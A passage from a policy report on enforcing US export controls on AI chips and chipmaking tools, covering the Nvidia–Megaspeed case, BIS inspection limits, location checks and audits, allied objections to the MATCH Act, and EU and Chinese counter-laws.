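| Nvidia or Jensen Huang broke export law | No charge; a Justice Department official said on 3 December that it had no evidence of wrongdoing |

Some details remain in dispute. The House summary says Jensen Huang did not know or could not recall why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. At the Senate hearing, he said it was because Megaspeed would not open some boxes for inspection (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*). He may have asked his staff in between. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, said he had told Huang about the block "right away", but Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026) dates the block to October 2025, four months later than the government does. The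 date matters because any sales Nvidia made between June and October would have come after BIS had asked for its records.

### Proving what a supplier knew

After a distributor resells a chip, Nvidia and the server maker are responsible for where it goes only if they had "knowledge" of the diversion (Avellar and Grunewald 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Jensen Huang told the House that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it "believed" was diverting them. That would not be a complete defence, because having reason to know is enough. If a customer refuses to open its boxes, the supplier has a strong reason to ask questions before shipping more.

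To convict a company of a crime, prosecutors must prove that it broke the rules wilfully. BIS can impose a civil fine without proving knowledge, but Grunewald and Fist write that it is reportedly reluctant to do so. They argue that companies therefore check their supply chains only as much as they must to avoid legal trouble. A supplier that investigates further may find something that makes its next sale a crime. In 2024, staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee recommended that BIS charge companies with knowing violations if they failed to look into red flags and diversion followed.

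Sales are easier to find and prove when a large company makes them openly. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion of hard drives. Seagate had kept supplying Huawei after its two main competitors stopped, so BIS did not have to trace secret shipments.

TSMC's position is less clear. Grunewald and Fist noted in June 2025 that the company was under investigation over chips it had made for Huawei. TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs, so investigators would have to show that it should have recognised a Huawei design even if another company had placed the order.

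Prosecutors also have to arrest the defendants. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper about using mobile networks to control where chips work, describes two other cases in which the defendants were in California. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals living near Los Angeles with shipping Nvidia chips through Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. In October 2026 agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over servers worth more than $300 million. In both cases, investigators used shipping and payment records to reconstruct the sales months or years later. A reseller who lives in Johor and never visits the United States is much less likely to be arrested, unless Malaysia agrees to extradite him.

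### Few inspectors, and only by invitation

According to Grunewald and Fist, BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia in 2025. It reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on its staff in 2024. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects. The six officers could visit them all in a year if each took about twenty, but they also cover China, India, Taiwan and Singapore, and every other kind of controlled product. Checking serial numbers properly at a large site would take them days.

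BIS's total budget in 2025 was $191 million. The White House requested $313 million for 2026 and $450 million for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even $450 million would be enough. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers' profits from three reported cases were probably more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget.

The administration describes its record as extremely strong. The Departments of Commerce and Justice count seventeen defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under President Trump, and say that fines in export cases of all kinds are eighteen times as high as under President Biden. A few large settlements can produce an increase like that, so it is weak evidence of how likely a small reseller is to get caught.

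Even with more officers, BIS would need the host government's permission. It inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers, and Singapore has also arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. Inside China, Chinese law and a US-Chinese agreement limit what BIS can investigate. BIS therefore usually has to build its case in the country that the chips left, where the remaining evidence may be empty server racks and forged delivery notes.

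Inspectors can also be deceived. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas after the real servers had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether the equipment runs, examine its labels for tampering and verify the identity of whoever shows them around.

### New companies and hidden owners

Entity List restrictions do not currently extend to a listed company's subsidiaries, so BIS has to find and list each one. This is why the November listing names several Megaspeed companies separately. The suspended Affiliates Rule would extend the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. If BIS lets the suspension end in January, a new Megaspeed subsidiary would be restricted from the day it was founded.

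The November 2026 rule on remote access partly fills this gap for advanced chips. A new company in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand would normally need a licence to receive the chips, even if BIS had not listed it. A company in a country the rule does not cover might not need one, unless its headquarters or parent was in China.

The Affiliates Rule would also miss a company in which a listed one held 49%, or a new company that the listed company's owners held personally. Chinese chip sellers told reporters that they work through several distributors and shell companies abroad, according to Grunewald and Fist. Someone can register a shell company in days, but BIS took seventeen months to list Megaspeed after inspecting it. A supplier can search corporate records for connections between a new customer and a listed company, which Avellar and Grunewald consider moderately effective, but the search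 will not reveal an owner whose name is missing from the records.

### Chips that never enter China

A Chinese company that can rent chips does not need to smuggle them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies worldwide could rent about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. Chinese customers must use far less than this upper limit, because customers elsewhere use most of it. Still, the limit is almost fourteen times Epoch's median estimate of smuggled computing power.

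Customs records don't show remote access to chips because no goods cross a border. To enforce the remote-access limits in its November 2026 rule, BIS needs to know who a data centre's customers are and how much each one uses, and only the operator has that information. A Chinese company could also rent through an intermediary. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia struggles to identify such users because they are not its own customers.

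Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much capacity a cloud provider supplies to each customer. If a small Singapore trading company rented enough chips to train a large AI model, an auditor would have good reason to ask who was using them. No one yet uses such audits to enforce export controls, and they would require access to commercially sensitive records. The audits would also need to be frequent, because a customer can finish a training run and close its account within months.

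### Which remedies would help with chips

**Whistleblower rewards.** The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay people who report export violations 10% to 30% of the resulting fine. Grunewald and Fist say a similar programme at the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission has helped the government collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011.

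The reward would be 30% of what the company pays, so an employee who reports a shell company with no assets would get almost nothing. The act would therefore encourage informants mainly at server makers, distributors and large data-centre operators. Their sales staff deal directly with resellers, so these informants could still expose resellers. People in China would take a much greater personal risk by cooperating with U.S. investigators.

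**Location checks.** The Chip Security Act would require exporters to verify where their chips are. The method that Avellar and Grunewald favour for continuous monitoring measures how quickly a chip replies to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes $t$ milliseconds, the chip's distance $d$ from the server in kilometres is at most

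$$d \le \frac{200\,t}{2}$$

A reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is within 400 kilometres. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so another computer near Singapore cannot answer for it. A slow reply proves much less, since a congested network also causes delays.

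Such checks could cut the time needed to discover a diversion from years to days, and would identify the missing chip so that investigators could trace who had sold it. They would not work while the chip was in a warehouse or on a ship, or if a smuggler left it disconnected, so BIS would have to treat a long period without a response as a reason to inspect. Nvidia has already introduced a voluntary system called Fleet Intelligence, but the customers with the most to hide are the least likely to use it, and Jensen Huang said that some customers and countries might not accept it.

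**Inspections and audits.** Inspectors can learn a lot from a small random sample. If a fraction $f$ of the chips is missing and they check $n$ at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is approximately

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If 5% of a site's chips are missing and inspectors check 50 at random, they have about a 92% chance of discovering that at least one is missing, whether the site has 2,000 chips or 200,000. But the inspectors must choose the serial numbers themselves and have a reliable list of the chips that should be there. BIS currently requires inventory logs only from data centres in a special approval programme. Avellar and Grunewald propose extending that requirement and letting accredited private auditors do some of the work. They also suggest asking owners at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips, which owners who no longer had them would struggle to do.

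Private auditors would do much of the work for BIS, but an auditor may be reluctant to report a data centre it depends on for fees. BIS could avoid this by choosing the auditor itself and billing the data centre for the audit.

New duties would be easier to enforce on distributors and server makers than on resellers, because Nvidia has only a few large distributors but many resellers around the world. Grunewald and Fist also propose that companies notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. BIS could require this under its existing powers, and the notifications would identify the importers, whose names Malaysia's trade minister has asked Washington for.

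A smuggler would not send in an honest notice, but BIS would only have to prove that the company sold the chip without notifying BIS, which is much easier than proving it knew the chip was going to China. This would help most against the Malaysian reseller, whose H200s stay under U.S. control. These duties would not reveal who was renting the chips unless BIS also required data centres to report their large customers.

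### Tools, parts and repairs inside Chinese factories

A new lithography machine is hard to hide. ASML plans to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, few enough for an official to list individually. Even if a toolmaker sells through a foreign subsidiary, investigators can get a large public company's records much more easily than a shell company's.

The controls are hard to enforce when they depend on which Chinese factory uses the machine. A chipmaker might buy an etching machine for a plant that makes older chips, then move it to one that makes AI processors. BIS cannot freely inspect either plant. Moving a lithography machine is harder to hide from its manufacturer, because it needs careful recalibration afterwards and the factory would usually want the manufacturer's help.

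Parts are more like chips, because a pump or valve is small, may fit many machines, and distributors can resell it several times before it reaches the factory. Servicing often leaves no customs record, since an engineer living in Shanghai can repair the machine or the toolmaker can send a software update over the internet. Investigators who discover the work may still have to prove that it was an upgrade and not an ordinary repair.

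Finished chips give only indirect evidence of equipment sales. Analysts can take apart a Huawei processor and see from its features that SMIC must have exposed some layers several times, but they cannot tell which machine SMIC used, when it arrived or who repaired it last.

Service engineers see a machine's serial number and which factory it is in, and they usually have a good idea of what the factory makes. A toolmaker that sends them in regularly would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to know these things. The MATCH Act's limits on servicing would make breaches simpler to define, since almost any unlicensed visit to a listed factory would be illegal, but they would also keep out the engineers, who are the best witnesses.

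Washington could instead ask allied governments to allow basic repairs if the toolmaker reports after each visit where the machine is and what work was done. China might forbid the reports, and a factory could keep engineers away from a machine it had moved. Whistleblower rewards would work better for toolmakers than for small chip resellers, because toolmakers could afford a large fine and employ many people who know what happens in the factories.

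## How allied and third-country governments respond

The United States can threaten Dutch and Malaysian companies without their governments' consent, but it would find and stop far more sales with those governments' help. The Dutch government decides whether ASML's engineers must report on their visits to Chinese factories, and the Malaysian government decides whether customs officers open a crate of servers. Some governments lack the legal powers to do what the United States wants, and others don't want to use their powers on American orders.

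### What allied law allows

CSIS compared the export-control powers of the main chipmaking allies in 2025. All these allies can control goods that no international agreement lists, but most have weaker powers over services and named buyers. The table also includes Taiwan's later listing of Huawei and SMIC.

| Government | Goods outside the international lists | Named buyers | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
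| United States | Yes | Entity List | Americans need a licence to help China make advanced chips |
| Netherlands, Germany | Yes, for public security | Only through sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction only |
| Japan | Yes, under a 1949 trade law | Weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses | Weapons of mass destruction only |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes, but narrower than the Entity List | Weapons of mass destruction, plus a law on industrial technology |
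| Taiwan | Yes | Yes, including Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 | Separate limits on helping China's chip industry |

EU member states issue their own export licences under a common EU regulation. Article 9 lets a member state require a licence, on public security grounds, for items not on the EU's control list. The Dutch government used it in June 2023 to control chipmaking equipment, so it did not have to show any connection to nuclear or chemical weapons. A minister issued the rule without a new act of parliament, and could add more of ASML's machines in the same way.

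The EU's lack of an Entity List matters less for machines on the export control list than for unlisted goods. An exporter has to name the recipient when it applies for a licence, so the Dutch government can already refuse every application to supply SMIC with a listed machine. But a German company can sell unlisted goods to SMIC without applying for a licence. To stop those sales, EU governments would have to use sanctions, which all 27 must approve.

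Allied governments find it harder to restrict services than goods. In October 2022 BIS told Americans that helping China make advanced chips could amount to supporting weapons of mass destruction. No ally interprets its own law that way. The Dutch government could disrupt repairs by adding parts and software made for particular machines to its export control list, but it would need a new legal basis to control the engineers' work. South Korea has used its law on industrial technology to stop companies taking know-how to China. That law protects the competitiveness of Korean companies, so it is better suited to stopping leaks of trade secrets than repairs that a Korean company wants to sell.

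Some allied controls have widened since the survey. In April 2025 the Netherlands extended its national controls to more measuring and inspection machines. That November the EU added some chipmaking equipment and advanced processors to the list that binds all its members, without waiting for agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia has a veto. These changes covered more goods but did not give European governments an Entity List or a general control on services.

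Allied controls also tend to cover only exports from the ally's own territory. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea, and Japanese suppliers legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. Allied governments object to American rules that apply abroad, but BIS's equipment rule prevents companies from avoiding allied controls on advanced tools in this way, because it applies when a Japanese company ships them from a plant in Malaysia.

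### The 2023 arrangement

The Dutch government stopped granting licences to export EUV machines to China in 2019, so it never had to pass a ban. After October 2022 the Biden administration wanted both the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the more advanced DUV machines as well.

According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, Washington issued its own controls first because Chinese factories were buying tools as fast as they could and because American officials wanted to show that they would not ask allies to accept a burden the United States had refused. Acting first was risky because it gave Dutch and Japanese toolmakers a Chinese market without American competitors. They had seen little point in spending billions to compete with Applied Materials or Lam Research, but now the investment might have been worthwhile. CSIS thought that with their help,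 China's factories could have been running again within a year or two, whereas China alone would probably have needed decades to replace the American tools.

The Japanese and Dutch prime ministers visited the White House within days of each other in January 2023, and by the end of the month the three governments had agreed. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because they still had details to settle. The governments published no text, probably to give China less reason to retaliate. The Dutch minister's letter to parliament that April, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (Tweede Kamer, 2023), described the new controls as national measures that were neutral between countries.

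People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the arrangement covered advanced lithography machines and a promise not to backfill American sales. Kevin Wolf, a former senior export-control official at the Commerce Department, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help Chinese factories make advanced chips. He also said that neither government would restrict named buyers, as the Entity List does, or control supplies specifically to Chinese toolmakers. The MATCH Act tries to fill all three gaps.

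The allies also took months to act. They announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan's controls began in July and the Dutch ones in September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July of that year, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway because China was building so many factories.

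Secrecy made the agreement easier because neither government had to admit that it was following an American request. With a public deadline, any Dutch minister who tightened the rules in the next year would seem to be obeying Congress.

### The Netherlands and the European Union

The Dutch government shares Washington's general concern but objects to the method. Answering a member of parliament's questions in May 2026, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, agreed that uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology were a security risk, but said that each country was responsible for its own export-control law (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026). In further answers in June, he called the Dutch approach "surgical" (Sjoerdsma, 2026). He said it followed from the EU regulation that Dutch policy was neutral between countries, that officials judged each application on its merits, and that an export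 control was not an export ban.

The MATCH Act would require a presumption of denial for all of China, which is hard to reconcile with a country-neutral law and case-by-case licensing. But it would also accept controls with "the same practical effect". The Dutch government could keep its law neutral, consider each Chinese application individually and refuse nearly all of them, as it has done with EUV machines. CSIS noted in 2023 that the Netherlands might never publish such a change in its licensing policy. This would probably be the easiest way for the Netherlands to comply on machines, but it would not cover servicing.

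Dutch economic policy is another obstacle. A government letter to parliament, Tweede Kamer (2023), lists keeping the country's technological leadership as one aim of Dutch export controls. Ministers who believe that losing the Chinese market would weaken ASML can therefore cite their own export-control policy when they oppose the bill.

By late November the Dutch were much blunter. The foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). On the same day the lower house called on Congress not to pass the bill "in this form" (Nieuws.nl, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*, 2026). It then wrote to Congress directly,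 which *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) describes as an uncommon step for a parliament. The members argued that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced a letter from the cabinet as well (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026).

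The words "in this form" leave room for a compromise on a narrower bill. If Congress passes the act anyway, Sjoerdsma reportedly plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and to ask Washington not to enforce it. This comes from a Reuters report relayed in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Asking for non-enforcement is more realistic than it sounds, because American officials would have wide discretion over which allied controls to accept as equivalent.

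EU trade ministers discussed the bill on 30 November. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch, and several ministers raised the matter with the U.S. trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report, quotes the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." The EU said it shared the American aim, according to *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026), a German news-agency report.

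Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reports that Šefčovič also said European controls were effective and there was "no leakage". The MATCH Act's supporters mainly object to sales and repairs that European law permits, which his answer doesn't address, though he may be right that nobody smuggles lithography machines out of Europe.

Washington can also point to a joint statement on trade from August 2025, in which the EU said it planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, to avoid leakage to "destinations of concern". The statement was a political commitment without legal force, and the passage was about the American AI chips that Europe intended to buy. Still, the statement makes it harder for Brussels to object in principle to aligning with American rules.

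Germany has its own industrial reasons to oppose the bill. Xinhua names Zeiss and Trumpf as key ASML suppliers and reports Zeiss's warning that the measures would disproportionately burden European technology companies. Zeiss has more at stake than Trumpf because it makes the optics for DUV machines, whereas Trumpf mainly supplies ASML with lasers for EUV machines, which China already cannot buy.

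### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

The MATCH Act could also affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, according to IO+. Japan's interests differ from those of the Netherlands because Tokyo Electron has strong American competitors. If Japan matched the American controls, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials and Lam Research would all lose Chinese sales, and none would gain on the others. Tokyo Electron can now take some orders that the American companies have to refuse. Japan could add tools to its list under the 1949 law, as it did in 2023, when it also said that the rules were not aimed at any particular country. It did not adopt a presumption of denial then, according to a Reuters report cited by CSIS, so the bill would require Japan to change its licensing policy as well as lengthen its list.

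South Korea's largest interest is the memory plants that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China. After Washington withdrew their standing permission to receive American tools, it switched to annual approvals and granted one for 2026. Each renewal gives Washington leverage and Seoul a reason to avoid a public quarrel. The MATCH Act exempts those plants. South Korea's smaller toolmakers would still have to give up Chinese customers, but they have less political weight than Samsung.

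Taiwan has been the most willing to cooperate. It announced that it would support enforcement of the October 2022 foreign direct product rule even before it listed Huawei and SMIC. Its government sees China's armed forces as a direct threat, and Taiwanese companies sell few of the tools that the MATCH Act would cover. TSMC has much more to lose from American penalties than from giving up restricted Chinese orders.

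### Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates

Chips pass through Singapore, Malaysia and the UAE on their way to other buyers, or stay there in data centres that foreign customers can use. These countries' governments need to know who has the chips and be able to punish people who lie about it, but they don't need to match a long list of controls on chipmaking tools.

Singapore's ministers have said that the country has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but that it does not condone companies using Singapore to evade them. In 2025, prosecutors charged the three men with fraud over the diverted servers, alleging that they had deceived the suppliers about who would use the machines. Because fraud requires deception, the charge would not apply to a reseller who sold openly to a Chinese customer.

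Malaysia has gone further on paper, requiring a permit since July 2025 to export, tranship or transit American AI chips. Companies must also notify the authorities 30 days in advance. A Malaysian reseller who ships H200s to Shenzhen without a permit therefore breaks Malaysian law, and Malaysia could prosecute him even if it refused to extradite him. But officials who don't know who imported the chips will struggle to notice when the chips leave, and the permit requirement doesn't stop Chinese customers from renting chips that stay in Malaysia.

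The UAE has given up some ties to China in return for American chips. Under American pressure, G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, promised to remove Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions. The U.S. government had a strong negotiating position because the UAE already needed U.S. licences for such chips and because it could deal with a single state-backed company. Malaysia's government would find it harder to make the same promise because many private companies run the data centres there.

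### The legal case against punishing a lawful sale

A state is generally free to decide whom it trades with, unless it has promised otherwise in a treaty. If the United States stops buying ASML's machines, it is making a decision about its own market. Fining ASML for a sale from Veldhoven to Shanghai, by contrast, applies American law to something a foreign company did abroad. International law normally lets a state apply its law to conduct only if the conduct happened on its territory, one of its nationals was responsible, or the conduct had serious effects there or threatened its security.

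European governments say that an American component is not enough to give the United States jurisdiction over a sale. The European Community argued during the 1982 pipeline dispute that goods and technology have no nationality, and a Dutch court reached a similar result that September. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had refused to deliver seismic sensors bound for the Soviet Union because of Reagan's ban. The court in The Hague found that neither nationality, American security, nor effects inside the United States justified the ban, and it ordered the company to deliver.

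A Chinese chipmaker could cite that ruling if ASML cancelled a service contract governed by Dutch law. But ASML's contracts may well excuse it when export rules change, and a court today might give more weight to American security. Members of parliament asked Sjoerdsma how real the risk of such claims was, but he gave no assessment in his June answers.

Washington replies that such sales threaten its security by strengthening the Chinese military, and that companies accept conditions when they choose to build products with American technology. The security argument is stronger for a machine that SMIC uses to make military AI chips than for one that makes chips for washing machines. The argument about conditions doesn't apply to a seller that uses no American technology.

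Blocking sanctions do far more damage than a fine under the export rules, but they are easier to defend in one respect, because OFAC can say it is only freezing property in the United States and telling Americans whom they may deal with. European governments reply that the purpose is still to control a foreigner's trade with a third country. But the EU has itself listed companies in China and the UAE for supplying Russia's military, and in July 2025 it sanctioned two small Chinese banks. It says these measures bind only people and companies under EU jurisdiction, which is much the same defence OFAC would use.

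World trade rules restrict some of the penalties more clearly. They generally forbid import bans and discrimination between members, so a ban on ASML's machines would need an exception. The security exception lets a government take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States says that panels may not review its use of this exception. Panels have disagreed, and in December 2022 they rejected the security defence of American steel tariffs because they found no such emergency. Washington would struggle to win a dispute with the Netherlands over lithography on that ground. It might do better with a separate part of the exception, which covers goods that supply a military establishment.

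None of this would help ASML much in practice, because Washington can block an adverse ruling by appealing it to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which no longer functions. China complained to the WTO about the American chip controls in December 2022, and Washington has tightened them several times since. But WTO rules still give the Dutch government a reason to keep its own law neutral between countries, because if the law openly singled out China, Beijing could file a complaint accusing the EU or the Netherlands of discrimination.

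### The EU's two defensive laws

Members of parliament asked Sjoerdsma whether European law could protect companies from the MATCH Act. He said it offered several ways to soften foreign extraterritorial rules, but he named none and declined to speculate about using them. The two obvious candidates are the 1996 blocking statute and the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which took effect in December 2023.

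The EU's blocking statute forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws, and a company that loses money because of them can sue whoever caused the loss. A company that would suffer serious harm by disobeying one of the laws can ask the European Commission for permission to comply. The annex covers U.S. sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but not U.S. export controls on chips. The Commission could add the MATCH Act to the annex unless the European Parliament or the member states objected.

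The statute did little for companies trading with Iran. The EU added the restored American sanctions to the annex in August 2018, after President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement. Total gave up a large gas project anyway, and the carmaker PSA suspended its joint ventures. Trade in goods between the EU and Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. Companies feared losing access to dollars much more than a European fine, which in Germany could not exceed €500,000. France, Germany and Britain created a payment channel called INSTEX, but it completed only one transaction, for medical supplies, before they closed it in 2023.

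In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled on a case in which Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary had cancelled an Iranian bank's phone and internet contracts. The court held that a company may not end a contract to obey the U.S. sanctions listed in the EU's blocking statute, even if no American official has told it to. If the evidence suggests that a company did so, the company has to prove otherwise. But the court said judges must consider how much the company could lose by keeping the contract, and Deutsche Telekom earned about half its revenue in the United States.

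The statute worked better as a bargaining tool in the 1990s. After the EU adopted it and complained to the World Trade Organization about the Cuba sanctions, the Clinton administration agreed in 1998 to waive sanctions on Total and two partners for an earlier $2 billion gas investment in Iran. The administration wanted to end a quarrel with U.S. allies, and the waiver was an easy way to do it.

If the EU applied its blocking statute to the MATCH Act, ASML would break European law by ceasing to service SMIC's machines because of the act, and American law by continuing. ASML can't build its DUV machines without light sources from San Diego, so it would almost certainly ask the Commission for permission to comply with the act. If the Commission agreed, the statute would only have added paperwork, and if it refused, it would endanger ASML, which the statute is meant to protect.

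The Anti-Coercion Instrument targets the foreign government instead. It applies when a country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The MATCH Act's deadline closely fits this description because it threatens to restrict a country's exports unless the country adopts particular laws. The case for using the instrument would be weaker against a U.S. export rule that covered a machine regardless of what the Dutch government did. The EU must also consider whether the other country is acting on a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, and the U.S. government would argue that Chinese military technology is such a concern.

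The Commission has about four months to investigate, and the member states then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether coercion exists. That decision requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Netherlands and the five countries that supported it on 30 November represent about 45% of the population and would need at least nine more governments to join them. If the EU started when the act became law, it could reach a finding within the 240 days in the June text. It would then have to try negotiation before imposing tariffs or limits on American services, investment or public contracts.

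European governments would find this hard in practice. They rely on the United States for weapons, and they didn't use the instrument in its first two years, even during the tariff dispute of 2025. Many have no chip-equipment industry to protect. The instrument is probably more useful for persuading Washington to soften the act than for responding after the deadline.

### American chips and Dutch machines

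The United States is asking its allies to give up sales of chipmaking tools to China while it licenses Nvidia to sell H200s there. A reader complained in a comment published by ChinaTalk that Congress wants to restrict ASML while the executive branch has spent a year arguing over whether to sell the chips. The two trades are similar in size. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, and ASML expects its sales of machines and services to China to average about €2.2 billion a quarter this year. The US government also collects a 25% tariff on the licensed chips, while the Dutch government would receive nothing for the sales ASML gave up.

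If Chinese factories can't get good chipmaking tools, they make fewer AI processors, and Chinese companies have more reason to buy Nvidia's. A European minister could fairly ask whether ASML would be giving up sales to China for allied security or to help Nvidia compete with Huawei.

Washington's best defense of selling chips to China while withholding chipmaking tools is that it can stop supplying chips at any time but can't take back a machine. On this reasoning, the policy is consistent because it keeps China as a customer. The MATCH Act would also bind American toolmakers, which are more comparable to ASML than Nvidia is.

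The reply is weaker if the aim is to limit China's computing power now, as it seems to be from the bill's findings on AI and military power, because a licensed H200 adds to that power as soon as it is running. Congress could partly answer the complaint by restricting chips in the same law, and the December defence bill reportedly does so for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If large-scale sales of licensed H200s resumed, allied governments would have good reason to repeat the complaint. Washington could offer to suspend those licences while the allies tightened their controls, which would cost Nvidia little as long as its shipments remain stopped.

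### What might persuade governments to join

Exempting countries that adopt equivalent controls is the inducement that requires the least of the United States. BIS already offers such an exemption in its chipmaking equipment rule, and the Dutch decision to control two more immersion lithography machines in 2024 suggests that governments value the right to license their own companies' exports. The June version of the MATCH Act weakens this incentive because it lets American officials decide whether to grant some of the relief to countries that comply. Congress could make that relief automatic without undermining the act's aims.

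Compensation would answer the economic objection most directly, but it would be expensive. ASML's Chinese sales should bring in about €5 billion this year before research and overheads. That is twice the €2.5 billion that the Dutch government promised in 2024 to improve housing, transport and education around Eindhoven, partly to keep ASML in the country. Full compensation would be too generous, because ASML could sell some of the machines elsewhere. Members of Congress would also find it hard to justify giving public money to a Dutch company when Applied Materials and Lam Research had received none for their own lost Chinese sales.

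An offer of access to American chips is worth most to governments that can't otherwise count on getting them. It worked with the UAE and could work with Malaysia, for example if data centres got faster licences in return for inventory records and unannounced inspections. It would matter little to the Netherlands, where companies can normally buy H200s without a U.S. licence. Washington could threaten to take that access away, but this would be another penalty and would probably anger the same governments.

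Shared licensing would address the complaint that Washington makes the decisions and other governments have to follow them. In its strongest form, allied officials would jointly approve sensitive sales to China, including American ones, but no US administration is likely to give the Dutch government a veto over Nvidia's sales. A milder version already exists in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons. Members tell each other when they refuse a licence, and agree not to approve essentially the same sale without consulting the government that refused it. For chip tools, this arrangement would make backfilling visible and embarrassing while leaving each government the final decision.

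A new supplier group could combine these arrangements. CSIS suggested in 2023 that the US agreement with the Netherlands and Japan could grow into one, and urged Germany and South Korea to join. With Taiwan, these six governments would cover most of the tools that matter, and without Russia they could agree on a list in months. The European members would need to fit the group's decisions into EU law, and Taiwan's diplomatic status would make a formal treaty awkward. Since December 2025 Washington has been building a wider partnership on chip and AI supply chains, called Pax Silica. Japan, South Korea and Singapore joined at the start, and the UAE joined in January 2026. Pax Silica has no binding export controls, but the toolmaking countries and data-centre hubs could use it to negotiate them.

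## China's countermeasures against companies that comply

Companies and governments that follow the American controls also have to consider how Beijing will respond. Since 2020 China has adopted laws that let it punish people for obeying foreign sanctions, and in 2026 it began to forbid compliance with particular foreign measures. It has seldom used these laws against third-country companies and is not known to have used them against a third-country toolmaker.

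### The laws that punish compliance

| Law | Whom it can punish | For what | Known use against a third-country company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking rules, January 2021 | Chinese people and companies, including foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries | Obeying a foreign law that Beijing has blocked | None |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, June 2021 | Anyone | Helping to make or carry out "discriminatory" measures against Chinese people or companies | American subsidiaries of a South Korean shipbuilder; two Lithuanian banks |
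| Unreliable entity list, 2020 | Foreign companies and people | Cutting off Chinese companies, or harming China's security | A Canadian chip-analysis company |
| Decree 834, April 2026 | Foreign companies and people | Disrupting supplies to Chinese companies | None |
| Decree 835, April 2026 | Anyone | Helping to carry out a foreign measure that Beijing has declared unlawful | No penalties, but two announcements about EU investigations |

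In 2021 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) issued the *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures*, which work much like the EU's blocking statute. These blocking rules apply when a foreign law stops Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country or its companies. An American rule that stopped SMIC from buying repair services from ASML would qualify. The Chinese company must report the restriction within 30 days, and the ministry can then issue an order forbidding compliance. The ministry can fine only Chinese people and companies, but a Chinese company that loses money can sue anyone who complied, including a foreign supplier.

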